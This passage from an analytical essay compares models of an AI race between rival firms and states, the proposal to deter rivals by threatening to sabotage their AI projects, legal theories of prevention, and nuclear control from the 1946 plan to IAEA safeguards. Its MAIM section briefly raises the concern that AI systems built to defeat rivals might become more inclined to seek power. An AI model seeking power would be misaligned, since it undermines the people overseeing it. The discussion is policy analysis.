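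Requiring a deposit deals with the problem that nobody may be left to punish, but not with the offender's inability to pay. Tan concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. The sum might not need to be that large, because Tan's formula charges the liability only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. If a racer forfeited the deposit for any uncertified deployment, 400 would be enough in the example, but that is still four times the value of the prize. A smaller deposit would help somewhat, particularly against disasters that people survive. An institution would also have to be able to hold a superpower's money and refuse to give it back.

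The other remedy is to share the prize. If the loser receives half of it, there is no advantage in being first. In the example, a share of 49% is enough to make the racers as cautious as the planner. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", an advance commitment to share very large profits from AI. Such a commitment would be hard to enforce, because the model assumes that the winner dominates everyone else. Military dominance would also be much harder to share than money.

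### If holding back can stop the rival

Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) reaches the opposite result. According to Tan, it finds that stable cooperation is possible once the loss from the catastrophe exceeds the first-mover advantage. In the paper's model, two countries choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI. The country that finishes first gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either has accelerated. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still has a chance x, less than half, of finishing first.

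Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a loss of c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, the gain is 20. When c is below 20, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. When c is above 20, neither country wants to be the one that creates the danger, so mutual restraint is stable.

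A larger catastrophe deters the countries in this model from accelerating because a country that accelerates alone creates the danger. But if one country is already accelerating, both suffer c whatever the other country does, so c cancels as it does in Tan's model. Mutual acceleration is therefore stable too, however large c is. Tan attributes the disagreement to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe countries that have not yet started to race, whereas Tan's are already racing and each assumes the other will keep accelerating.

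The two results are compatible, but neither shows whether real rivals can still expect restraint from each other. Katzke and Futerman (2024) think rivals can. They call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and conclude that cooperation to control it is achievable.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries in their model choose again each round until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat works best if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. It is much weaker near the end of a race, because a country that cheats may reach AGI before the punishment has done it any harm.

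Fudenberg and Koh give racers another way to respond to each other. Their model has five main steps:

1. Two firms advance a technology at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good.
2. Progress raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's. A disaster would end both firms' profits permanently.
3. A firm that stops goes on earning from what it has already built. The hazard ends only when both have stopped.
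4. If its rival's technology stood still, a firm would continue for as long as progress raised its profits at a faster rate than the hazard rate. If another year of work adds 20% to its profits, it will accept a hazard of up to 20% a year.
5. Beyond that point, each firm wants to stop if the other does. With perfect monitoring, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this at once and stop too, so neither goes any further.

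Some executives say they have similar preferences. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

The hazard rate in this model falls to zero without any outside threat, as long as both firms are rational and can see what the other is doing. That contradicts premise 3. But the firms may run a large risk before they stop. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year and doubles every year, while progress raises profits by 20% a year. The firms stop after 4.3 years, by which time the cumulative chance of disaster has reached 24%. They accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. A government that also counted everyone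 else's losses would want them to stop much earlier.

The models differ mainly in what they assume about a racer that holds back:

| Model | If one racer holds back | Effect of a greater danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | The rival deploys anyway | None, or a faster race if each side thinks it is safer |
| Abraham and colleagues | The rival may hold back too, which avoids the danger | Mutual restraint becomes stable above a certain cost |
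| Fudenberg and Koh, perfect monitoring | The rival sees it and, past a certain hazard, stops too | Both firms stop earlier |

The two models also differ in what the loser keeps. Tan's loser gets nothing, while a firm that stops in Fudenberg and Koh's model keeps a business that a rival can erode by continuing. The more profits depend on being ahead, the higher the hazard their firms may accept before stopping. In one example, firms that split the market evenly no matter who is ahead stop when the hazard reaches 30% a year. If market share depends moderately on who is ahead, they may continue until it reaches 80%. Sharing the prize therefore helps in both models. If the first superintelligence would leave everyone else powerless, Tan's assumption about the loser is more realistic.

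### Slow monitoring and low trust

Real racers can hide what they are doing, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay. The firm that stops first falls behind, and the hazard continues until the rival notices. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster becomes self-enforcing because neither firm gains by stopping alone, though outcomes in which both stop remain possible.

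In the illustrative case, where the hazard is 100% a year, endless racing is self-enforcing only if the average delay exceeds 15 years. Firms will stop despite long delays because the danger is so great that even a slim hope of ending it makes stopping worthwhile. A higher hazard makes coordination even easier, contrary to Tan's result. When detection is fast, both firms always stop eventually, although they may overshoot by roughly the length of the delay. At a hazard of 100% a year, six extra months of racing carry a 39% chance of disaster.

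Distrust is a bigger problem. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be a "crazy type" that never stops, which puts Becker's uncalculating actor inside the race. What the rational firms do then depends on how confident they are that the other is rational too. If the average delay in the illustrative case is two years, the outcomes are as follows:

- Below about 9% confidence, neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
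- Between 9% and 17%, the firms may both stop at once or may both race until disaster. Either outcome is self-enforcing.
- Above 17%, two rational firms probably stop. At 50% confidence, the chance that they race forever is at most about 4%.

These low thresholds apply only to rational firms. Trust can persuade a rational firm to stop, but an irrational one never stops, and then disaster is certain whatever the other firm does. If each firm actually has a 50% chance of being rational, there is a 75% chance that at least one is not. Even if each is 90% likely to be rational, that chance is 19%.

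Where trust is very low, a modest improvement in monitoring could even do harm. A firm that doubts its rival is tempted to keep going until it can confirm that the rival has stopped, and faster detection shortens that wait. At about 8% confidence in the illustrative case, the firms can agree to stop together if detection takes more than 2.3 years on average. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, the agreement breaks down and both race until disaster. Below about seven months, stopping becomes possible again because a firm is willing to stop first and wait for its rival to follow.

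Tan sees a different danger in transparency late in the race. While both states are far from AGI, inspections reassure them and remove the pressure to hurry. Near the end, however, inspections can show the trailing state that its rival is about to win, which may lead it to deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with an agreement to share the prize.

### Threatening to sabotage the rival

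Hendrycks and colleagues propose a deterrence scheme for rival states called *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM). Each state would threaten to disable any project that seemed likely to give a rival dominance through superintelligence. The measures range from covert sabotage, to cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centres.

MAIM's name imitates mutual assured destruction, in which each side deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM works by pre-emption, so it doesn't depend on retaliation or the victim knowing who attacked it. In Snyder's terms, it is mostly denial. It can therefore work against a government that ignores the threat, provided the sabotage succeeds. It also changes the choice in Tan's model, because a state that can disable its rival's project no longer has to deploy first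 to avoid losing.

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible now. Leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Critics doubt the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that halts its project loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, namely the project, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. In the formula above, pF is close to zero, and the scheme depends almost entirely on lowering s.

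Hendrycks and Khoja reply that carrying on would have drawbacks for the state. It would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures against it. If rivals threatened the riskiest methods most severely, especially fully automated AI research, the state would have a reason to choose safer ones. They don't believe that a state expecting all this would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences. That may be right about most governments, but it is a prediction about how leaders would behave, and there could be exceptions even if it is generally accurate.

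The objection most relevant to outright prevention is that sabotage delays projects without ending them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that AI also advances through better algorithms and chips, and that attacks on large data centres would not stop this progress. Developers might eventually be able to pass today's frontier without large data centres. They find it implausible that deterrence could halt progress permanently, though it might slow development of the most advanced systems for a while.

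Suppose a project needs three uninterrupted years of work, and saboteurs destroy all its progress at random moments, once a year on average. The project will take 19 years on average to finish. If better methods cut the work to one year, it will take only 1.7 years on average at the same rate of sabotage. The saboteurs would have to strike much more often to keep the average at 19 years, and the projects would be getting smaller and easier to hide.

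Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept the limit. They argue that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, and hope it will delay destabilising projects "for some years" until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect some benefit from extra years of safety research, but they worry that governments would use those years to build AI systems designed to defeat their rivals, which might make the systems more inclined to seek power.

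Plans of this kind also assume that outsiders can recognise a dangerous level of progress in time to interrupt it, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes in discussing an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis argues that AI systems doing their own research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. They answer that most projections put this at months to years, and that inspections would allow states to agree on an earlier limit. An earlier limit would leave more time to act, but states would then be attacking projects that were further from doing harm, on weaker evidence.

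Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that mistakes could lead to war. If AI projects became very hard to hack or infiltrate, missiles would be the only threat left. A state that wrongly believed its rival was training a powerful system in a particular data centre might then fire on it and risk a nuclear exchange. They add that the scheme works only if all the important governments already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who "doesn't get the word".

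Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race for superintelligence creates these dangers, because frightened states would consider sabotage with or without a policy of MAIM. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) offers some support. In a single-round game between the United States and China, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, even though cooperation would give both the most growth. The possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable, while including existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

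MAIM may well be safer than an unmanaged race, in which nobody has said what would provoke an attack. It compares less well with an agreement that inspectors can verify, because it adds a constant risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja see it as a route to such an agreement, because wary governments are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations.

Terrorists and other small groups are a separate problem, since they may have no known data centre to threaten and may not respond to threats. Hendrycks and colleagues rely instead on non-proliferation, which means keeping such groups from getting the most capable AI and the chips that run it.

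## Laws and institutions that remove the means

A law can threaten to punish people who build a dangerous technology. It can also try to make them unable to build it by controlling a *precursor*, which is a material, machine, skill or step that the project needs. This can stop people who ignore threats, provided they need the precursor and can't get it elsewhere.

Legal scholars have mostly developed this idea for ordinary offences such as mail theft and drunk driving. The most ambitious plan of this kind came before their work, in 1946, when a panel advising the US government proposed that an international body own or lease all the world's useful uranium deposits.

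### When the law steps in

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has classified methods of law enforcement by who acts, what sanction they use and when they step in. He did so first in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) and later in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), which distinguishes three times at which the state can act:

- Before the act, usually by preventing it. Officials fence off a reservoir so that nobody can pollute it, or refuse to let a nuclear power plant open.
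- After the act, whether or not it did any harm. An inspector fines a hotel for having no sprinklers, even though there has been no fire.
- After the harm. The victims of a fire sue the hotel.

Acting early makes most sense when penalties would not work. Shavell gives the example of an act that brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty that applies only if the harm occurs will deter this person only if they have at least 500 to lose, because a 10% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. A penalty certain to follow the act deters anyone with at least 50 to lose. In a first-success race, where a penalty after the harm may come too late, the choice is between punishing attempts and preventing them.

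The choice between prevention and punishment also depends on who knows more about the danger. If officials know that an insecticide causes cancer and its users don't, banning it works better than punishing the users later. But if officials know only that some members of a large group are dangerous, prevention restricts everyone in the group. A state that can't tell which gun owners will threaten people may do better to let them all carry guns and punish those who brandish them. Dangerous projects often combine both problems, because a government may know that a type of research is risky without knowing which laboratories are close to success.

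The last consideration is cost. Fencing a reservoir is cheaper than surrounding it with police officers, but putting an officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be far too expensive. Preventing a dangerous project is therefore most practical when there is a single barrier, like the reservoir fence, that every such project has to cross and few other people need to.

Shavell's model has only one act, but real projects have many steps. The state can prevent a later step by punishing an earlier one, as criminal law has long done through offences such as attempt and conspiracy. Cuéllar, in *The Institutional Logic of Preventive Crime*, adds that making something a crime can help officials find out about it. After the United States made money laundering a crime, for example, it was easier to argue that banks should have to report more. A law against buying a precursor for a forbidden project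 could similarly justify requiring suppliers to report their sales of it.

### Steel mailboxes and cars that detect alcohol

In *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior*, Cheng (2006) uses "fiat" for the usual method of lawmaking, in which a legislature forbids something and the police punish those who do it anyway. He contrasts this with "structure", which changes the conditions that make the behaviour possible. If the post office collected letters in open wicker baskets and neighbours kept reading them, a legislature could raise the penalty and have the police watch a few baskets. It could instead require steel boxes, which the post office actually uses and few people try to open.

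A steel mailbox reduces theft in two ways. First, a thief has to spend time picking the lock or carry conspicuous cutting equipment, which makes an arrest more likely. Cheng calls this Type I structure. It still depends on the police and mostly supports what the previous section called deterrence by punishment. Second, the box stops most people from stealing letters at all. Cheng calls this Type II structure, which needs no police and is what the previous section called denial.

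Laws that remove the means work best when the state can regulate a few institutions instead of millions of individuals. A city that wants homeowners to clear snow from their pavements has to deal with them directly, whereas companies are few, easy to find and keen to stay on good terms with the government. In the United States, tax compliance is far higher for wages, interest and dividends, where employers and banks withhold tax or report the income, than for income without such arrangements. The advantage of regulating a few institutions is one reason proposals to restrict AI often focus on the few companies that make advanced chips.

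Cheng accepts that determined thieves will still get into some mailboxes, but he doesn't consider this a serious problem because the police can deal with a small group of offenders much more easily than with a large one. That is right for stolen letters, but in a first-success race the projects that get past the barrier are likely to be the most capable. Stopping only the weaker ones can therefore leave most of the danger in place, as in the earlier example of ten unequal projects.

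The legal scholar Michael Rich goes further than Cheng. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, he defines an *impossibility structure* as a government mandate that aims to make an offence effectively impossible to commit. A device that automatically brakes every car at a red light would be one, but a camera that photographs everyone who runs the light isn't, because drivers can still choose to run it and pay the fine. An impossibility structure also applies to everyone, without a court first finding that a particular person is dangerous. A law that requires a breath-test lock in every new car therefore creates an impossibility structure, while a judge who orders a convicted drunk driver to use one is using traditional crime control.

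Rich's main example is the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety, which the US government and carmakers began developing in 2008 with a budget of $10 million over five years. Its sensors would measure alcohol through a driver's breath or skin, and the car would not move if the driver was over the legal limit. Accidents involving drunk drivers killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2009, almost a third of all road deaths, even though governments had spent decades on harsher penalties, education and checkpoints. In 2021 Congress told the road-safety regulator to write a rule requiring new cars to have technology that prevents drunk driving. The regulator missed the November 2024 deadline.

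### What people lose when they cannot break a law

In the 1970s, American regulators briefly required an impossibility structure in new cars, which would not start unless the occupants had fastened their seatbelts. Congress ended the requirement after complaints about "Big Brother". Rich takes such objections seriously. Some legal scholars have since asked whether people need a "right to violate the law", which would limit the state's use of technology that compels obedience.

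Rich gives several reasons for leaving people able to disobey. Someone might have to drive while over the alcohol limit to get a pregnant woman to hospital. A prosecutor or jury could excuse the offence, but a car that locks out drunk drivers would prevent the trip. Disobedience also helps societies get rid of bad laws. Mildred and Richard Loving overturned Virginia's ban on interracial marriage in 1967 by appealing against their convictions for breaking it. If the state had made their marriage impossible, they would have had no convictions to appeal against. People might not even have realised that the law was restricting them, so they would have had less reason to argue about it.

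This case for disobedience is weak when a single violation could be catastrophic. The Lovings' marriage harmed nobody, but no one could reasonably test a ban on engineered plagues by releasing one. Opponents of such a ban could still campaign against it, or challenge it in court by breaking a minor rule about buying equipment. Emergencies are harder to handle. Rich considers an override that would let a drunk driver start the car but alert the police, but doubts it would work because drunk people would overuse it. If a dangerous project had a similar override, the police might arrive after the harm was done, so officials would have to approve any exception in advance.

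The objection to laws that never change may be stronger for dangerous technologies than for drunk driving. A legislature can misjudge how dangerous a technology is, and if nobody can work on it, researchers may never produce the evidence that would correct the mistake. A sensible ban would therefore need regular reviews and an exemption for safe research into the danger.

Errors also matter more. A system that checks 10 million legitimate orders for laboratory materials a year and wrongly blocks one in a thousand would disrupt 10,000 pieces of lawful work, perhaps including medical research. Rich argues that wrongly preventing someone from doing something is less serious than wrongly convicting them, so the state can accept more such mistakes. That argument is stronger when a catastrophe is possible, but the researchers whose orders are blocked are still harmed.

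If the same system blocks 99% of dangerous orders and people place ten of them a year, the chance that at least one gets through within 30 years is 95%. Not every such order would lead to a completed project, but blocking 99% of attempts is far from making them impossible. Rich also warns that people may switch to a different method of committing the same offence, and that the police may lose interest once the offence becomes rare, which would leave the most committed offenders with little to fear.

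### Trying to stop the spread of knowledge

A precursor can be an idea, and in 1979 the US government tried to keep one from spreading. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had worked out the design from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons factories. The government argued that this made no difference because, under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who produced it, unless officials declassify it.

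In *United States v. The Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publishing the technical details. American courts very rarely forbid publication in advance, and eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren agreed that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country to develop a hydrogen bomb faster. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war that killed everyone, which would make the right to publish worthless. The argument for outright prevention similarly holds that an irreversible harm outweighs a serious but correctable one.

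The injunction against *The Progressive* lasted about six months. During that time, a researcher found detailed reports on hydrogen bombs in a library at Los Alamos that was open to the public. Officials had declassified the reports by mistake. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same information as the article. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in its November issue.

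The court could stop one magazine from publishing, but to keep the secret the government had to stop everyone who knew it or could work it out. Stopping the spread of knowledge is a weakest-link problem, and a single failure is usually permanent because nobody can recall all the copies. An injunction may still usefully delay the spread if a defence is being developed.

Publication was probably not very dangerous in this case. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, and a fission bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which very few governments could make. If would-be builders lacked only the knowledge, publishing it could be disastrous, and the case suggests that courts would struggle to prevent publication.

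### Why the 1946 panel did not rely on inspectors

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the fullest plan for taking the means of building a weapon out of national control, and it concentrated on materials. Five consultants wrote it for a State Department committee seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima. It is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. The other consultants were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric.

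The consultants unanimously rejected the first idea they considered, in which countries would promise not to build atomic bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. They concluded that this offered "no prospect of security", mainly because the peaceful and military uses of atomic energy share most of the same steps. A country could legally mine uranium, enrich it and run reactors, and then only its good faith would keep it from building a bomb.

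The consultants also thought inspectors would struggle for practical reasons. Inspectors can't look for a type of factory they have never heard of, so they would have to know at least as much as the people they were checking. By one estimate, it would take 300 people to guard against diversion at a single gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium. Inspectors would also have to keep track of individual scientists, and probably students. Citizens of every country would resent foreigners prying into their factories. The consultants doubted that talented people would want a job that was entirely about looking for bad faith, and they compared the likely recruits to the squads that had enforced Prohibition in the United States.

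Even good inspectors would not end the rivalry between countries. Each government would fear that its neighbours were cheating, and this fear would give it a reason to cheat too. Barnard and colleagues still considered inspection vital to any plan, but wanted to change what inspectors had to look for.

Controlling the raw material was possible because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and thorium, the other candidate, was useless without it. Geologists believed that concentrated uranium deposits occurred only in special conditions, so a control agency would have a limited area to survey. The consultants admitted that their task would have been vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

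They were less successful at predicting new technology. They thought that the fusion reactions that power the sun would be impossible to maintain on earth for the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Controlling uranium would still have covered the new weapon, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off. A control on something that every design requires can still work when forecasts about the designs are wrong.

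### What the authority would own

Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 (the isotope used in bombs), and making the weapon itself. They proposed giving an international Atomic Development Authority a monopoly on these activities and leaving all others open to countries and companies, in some cases under licence.

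| Activity | Who could do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, less strictly, thorium | Only the authority | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | Only the authority | Produces uranium-235 |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Only the authority | Produces the other bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | Only the authority | Keeps it ahead of anyone trying to evade control |
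| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone | Cannot contribute to a weapon |
| Running small research reactors | Licence holders | Too little material, and in the wrong form |
| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | Licence holders, under supervision | Turning the fuel into a few bombs might take two or three years |

Denatured fuel contains an added substance that makes it unsuitable for bombs until someone removes it. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan relied heavily on denaturing, and people questioned it almost at once. Twelve days after releasing the plan, the government announced that a group of Manhattan Project scientists had met to assess how much safety denaturing provided (Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). Denaturing works reasonably well for uranium, which becomes unusable in a bomb if it contains enough of the common isotope. Plutonium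 is much harder to denature, and in 1962 the United States successfully tested a weapon made with plutonium that it classed as reactor-grade.

The main advantage of international ownership was that inspectors would no longer have to judge intentions. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to work out what the uranium is for. But any mine outside the authority's control is a violation if only the authority may mine uranium, and the consultants called the mere existence of such a mine a "red light". A rule about who may own a mine also avoids a difficulty that Rich finds with impossibility structures, which is that many crimes depend on what the offender intended, and a machine cannot measure that.

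Ownership would also help the authority recruit scientists, who might want to develop a new source of energy even if they would never join a police force. Their own work would help them understand what others were doing. The authority could choose plant designs that made theft easy to detect, and could leave a uranium deposit unmined if it would be too hard to audit. If it suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it might present its evidence to the International Court of Justice, which could ask the country to let inspectors in.

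### Seizure as an alarm

The authority's mines and factories would still stand on some country's territory, and that country's army could seize them. Barnard and colleagues proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries to maintain a "strategic balance". A country that seized the plants on its soil would gain little or no head start, because other countries would have similar plants on theirs. They also could not mistake the seizure for anything innocent.

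The aggressor would still need time to make weapons. Arms-control specialists now call this *breakout time*, the time a project needs to succeed once it stops complying or is discovered. The consultants wanted it to be long enough for other countries to respond, alone or together. Their plan gave those countries a warning, and they could then choose to go to war or to seize the plants on their own territory and build bombs too.

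If one country had broken out in 1946, building their own bombs would have been a tolerable fallback for the others, because completing a bomb does not by itself cause the harm. In a race where the first success does cause the harm, that fallback would be no defence, and distributing the plants would give more countries the means to finish. The other countries would have to stop the aggressor within the breakout time.

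The authority's own research raises the same problem. It would study atomic explosives to recognise new dangers, which is reasonable if it can be trusted not to use what it makes. But if a technology causes harm as soon as anyone first completes it, an authority with a monopoly on it would have to stop short of completing it, or it could cause the harm it was set up to prevent.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

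President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June 1946 Baruch proposed an international authority much like the consultants', but he added penalties for countries that broke the rules and insisted that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape them. Acheson had objected that threatening punishment would add nothing to the treaty and would almost certainly make the Soviet Union reject it. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, whatever the voting rules were.

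The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied in an address that the International Panel on Fissile Materials dates to 19 June. He proposed a treaty that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require countries to destroy the ones they had within three months. Countries would punish violations under their own laws, and the veto would remain. The proposal had no serious system of inspection and was essentially the kind of promise that the consultants had rejected as unenforceable.

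The two sides also disagreed about who should take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to foreign surveyors and give up its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The Americans were offering to give up a good deal eventually, but the United States would decide when to stop making bombs. In a passage reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants concede that any plan for international control would probably speed up the end of the American monopoly. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just for the negotiations could shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

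In December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about how much Baruch's changes mattered, but many doubt that the original version would have succeeded either. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and his spies had already supplied much of the American design. He had little reason to trust an authority in which the United States and its allies would have a majority, or to let its staff travel around a closed country. American leaders were unwilling to give up their weapons in return for only a promise. The historian Barton Bernstein concluded that neither government would take the risks that the other considered necessary for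 an agreement.

The plan therefore failed without being tried, so it provides little evidence about whether an authority that owned all the uranium could have prevented secret bombs. Its failure is evidence of how hard it is to get states to agree, particularly when one has already built the weapon and another is close behind. Most countries eventually accepted national nuclear programmes under international inspection, an arrangement closer to what the consultants had considered inadequate.

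### Four designs

The methods in this section fall into four groups, and a government or treaty can combine them:

| Design | How it works | Example | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own the dangerous steps | Only one authority may carry them out | Uranium mines in the 1946 plan | A state seizes the facilities, or the authority misuses them |
| Control precursors | Suppliers keep an essential item from unapproved buyers | Blocking sales of ingredients for explosives | Smuggling, a substitute, or a method that needs less of the item |
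| License | Officials approve each project in advance and set conditions | Research reactors in the 1946 plan | A licence holder lies, or changes the equipment later |
| Remove the prize | Finishing first brings no special advantage | Sharing the profits from AI | Someone wants the result anyway |

Owning the dangerous steps and controlling precursors can stop people who are determined to go ahead. Licensing alone cannot, because someone with the necessary equipment can work without a licence. Licensing is much stronger when a licence is the only way to get an essential material, such as the fuel that the authority would have leased to reactor operators.

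Removing the prize works only by changing what people decide to do. Cheng mentions research on New York City's buses, where robberies fell after passengers began paying with tokens and drivers carried less cash. Robbers could still attack drivers but had less reason to. The change would not have stopped someone who wanted to hurt a driver. Similarly, sharing the benefits of a dangerous technology would not stop a group that wanted a catastrophe.

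The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report concluded that no single point of control would be reliable enough, and that every stage from the mine to the bomb needed some control. Adding a second barrier can greatly reduce the risk if it is independent of the first. If each barrier stops 99% of attempts and there are ten attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds within 30 years is about 95% with one barrier and 3% with two. Most of that gain disappears if the same failure can defeat both barriers, for example when a government that controls both the mine and the enrichment plant decides to cheat.

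## Nuclear non-proliferation as a system of detection and deterrence

Instead of the 1946 plan, most countries accepted inspections under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine have them. The NPT's inspectors try to catch cheating early and often enough to discourage it, and its members can legally resign. It was therefore never a system of outright prevention, although people who want to ban other technologies often cite the small number of nuclear-armed countries.

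### The bargain and the right to leave

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV gives all members a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Many countries thought the bargain unfair from the start. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* recounts that Argentina's representatives called it "the disarmament of the disarmed".

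Article IV is the main difference from the 1946 plan. A member may enrich uranium and separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, as long as the purpose is peaceful and inspectors can check the material. It can therefore legally own much of what a weapons programme needs, which is the situation the 1946 consultants wanted to avoid.

A member can also leave the treaty with three months' notice. Article X requires it to state that extraordinary events "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country", but it judges this for itself. Its inspection agreement normally ends when it leaves, although some suppliers insist on a fallback agreement that keeps whatever they sold under inspection.

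A treaty without a withdrawal clause might not be much stronger. *IAEA Safeguards: Aims, Limitations, Achievements* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 1983) points out that nobody can prevent a government from leaving a treaty once it has decided to. A clause that requires notice at least warns other countries. They might take the withdrawal as a declaration that the government intends to build a bomb, and might respond with sanctions or force.

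### What the inspectors look for

The IAEA, founded in 1957, uses accounting and inspections, together called *safeguards*, to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Its agreements with NPT members follow the model in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 gives safeguards two aims, the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence "by the risk of early detection", and does not mention making diversion impossible.

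Other paragraphs limit the inspections. Inspectors must avoid hampering a country's economic development and may ask only for the minimum information they need. A government can object to individual inspectors. Uranium mines, where the 1946 plan would have started its controls, are exempt from the normal procedures.

Nuclear inspections work like a bank audit. Each government keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare them with their own measurements. Inspectors use cameras and seals to monitor the material between visits. They then report how much material they can't account for and how accurate that figure is.

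To plan this work, the IAEA has to define "significant" and "timely". A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one bomb, allowing for waste. The *conversion time* is how long it would take to turn the material into metal bomb parts if everything else were ready. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives the current values for both, and the detection goals below come from the 2001 edition.

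| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a sudden diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In the first row, the inspectors could meet their goal and still discover the theft about three weeks after the bomb parts were finished. The IAEA knew about this problem and explained in 1983 that a complete stocktake requires a plant to shut down and clean out its equipment, which often takes more than seven to ten days. A plant that did this every seven to ten days would have no time for production. Most operators were reluctant to accept more than one or two stocktakes a year, so inspectors filled the gaps with cameras,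 seals and partial counts.

### How much failure the targets allow

The 2001 glossary gives two standard detection probabilities for material accounting, 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"). Inspectors would miss one diversion in ten at the high level and four in five at the low level. Cameras and seals, which these figures exclude, raise the chance of detection, but in 1983 the IAEA had no satisfactory way to calculate by how much.

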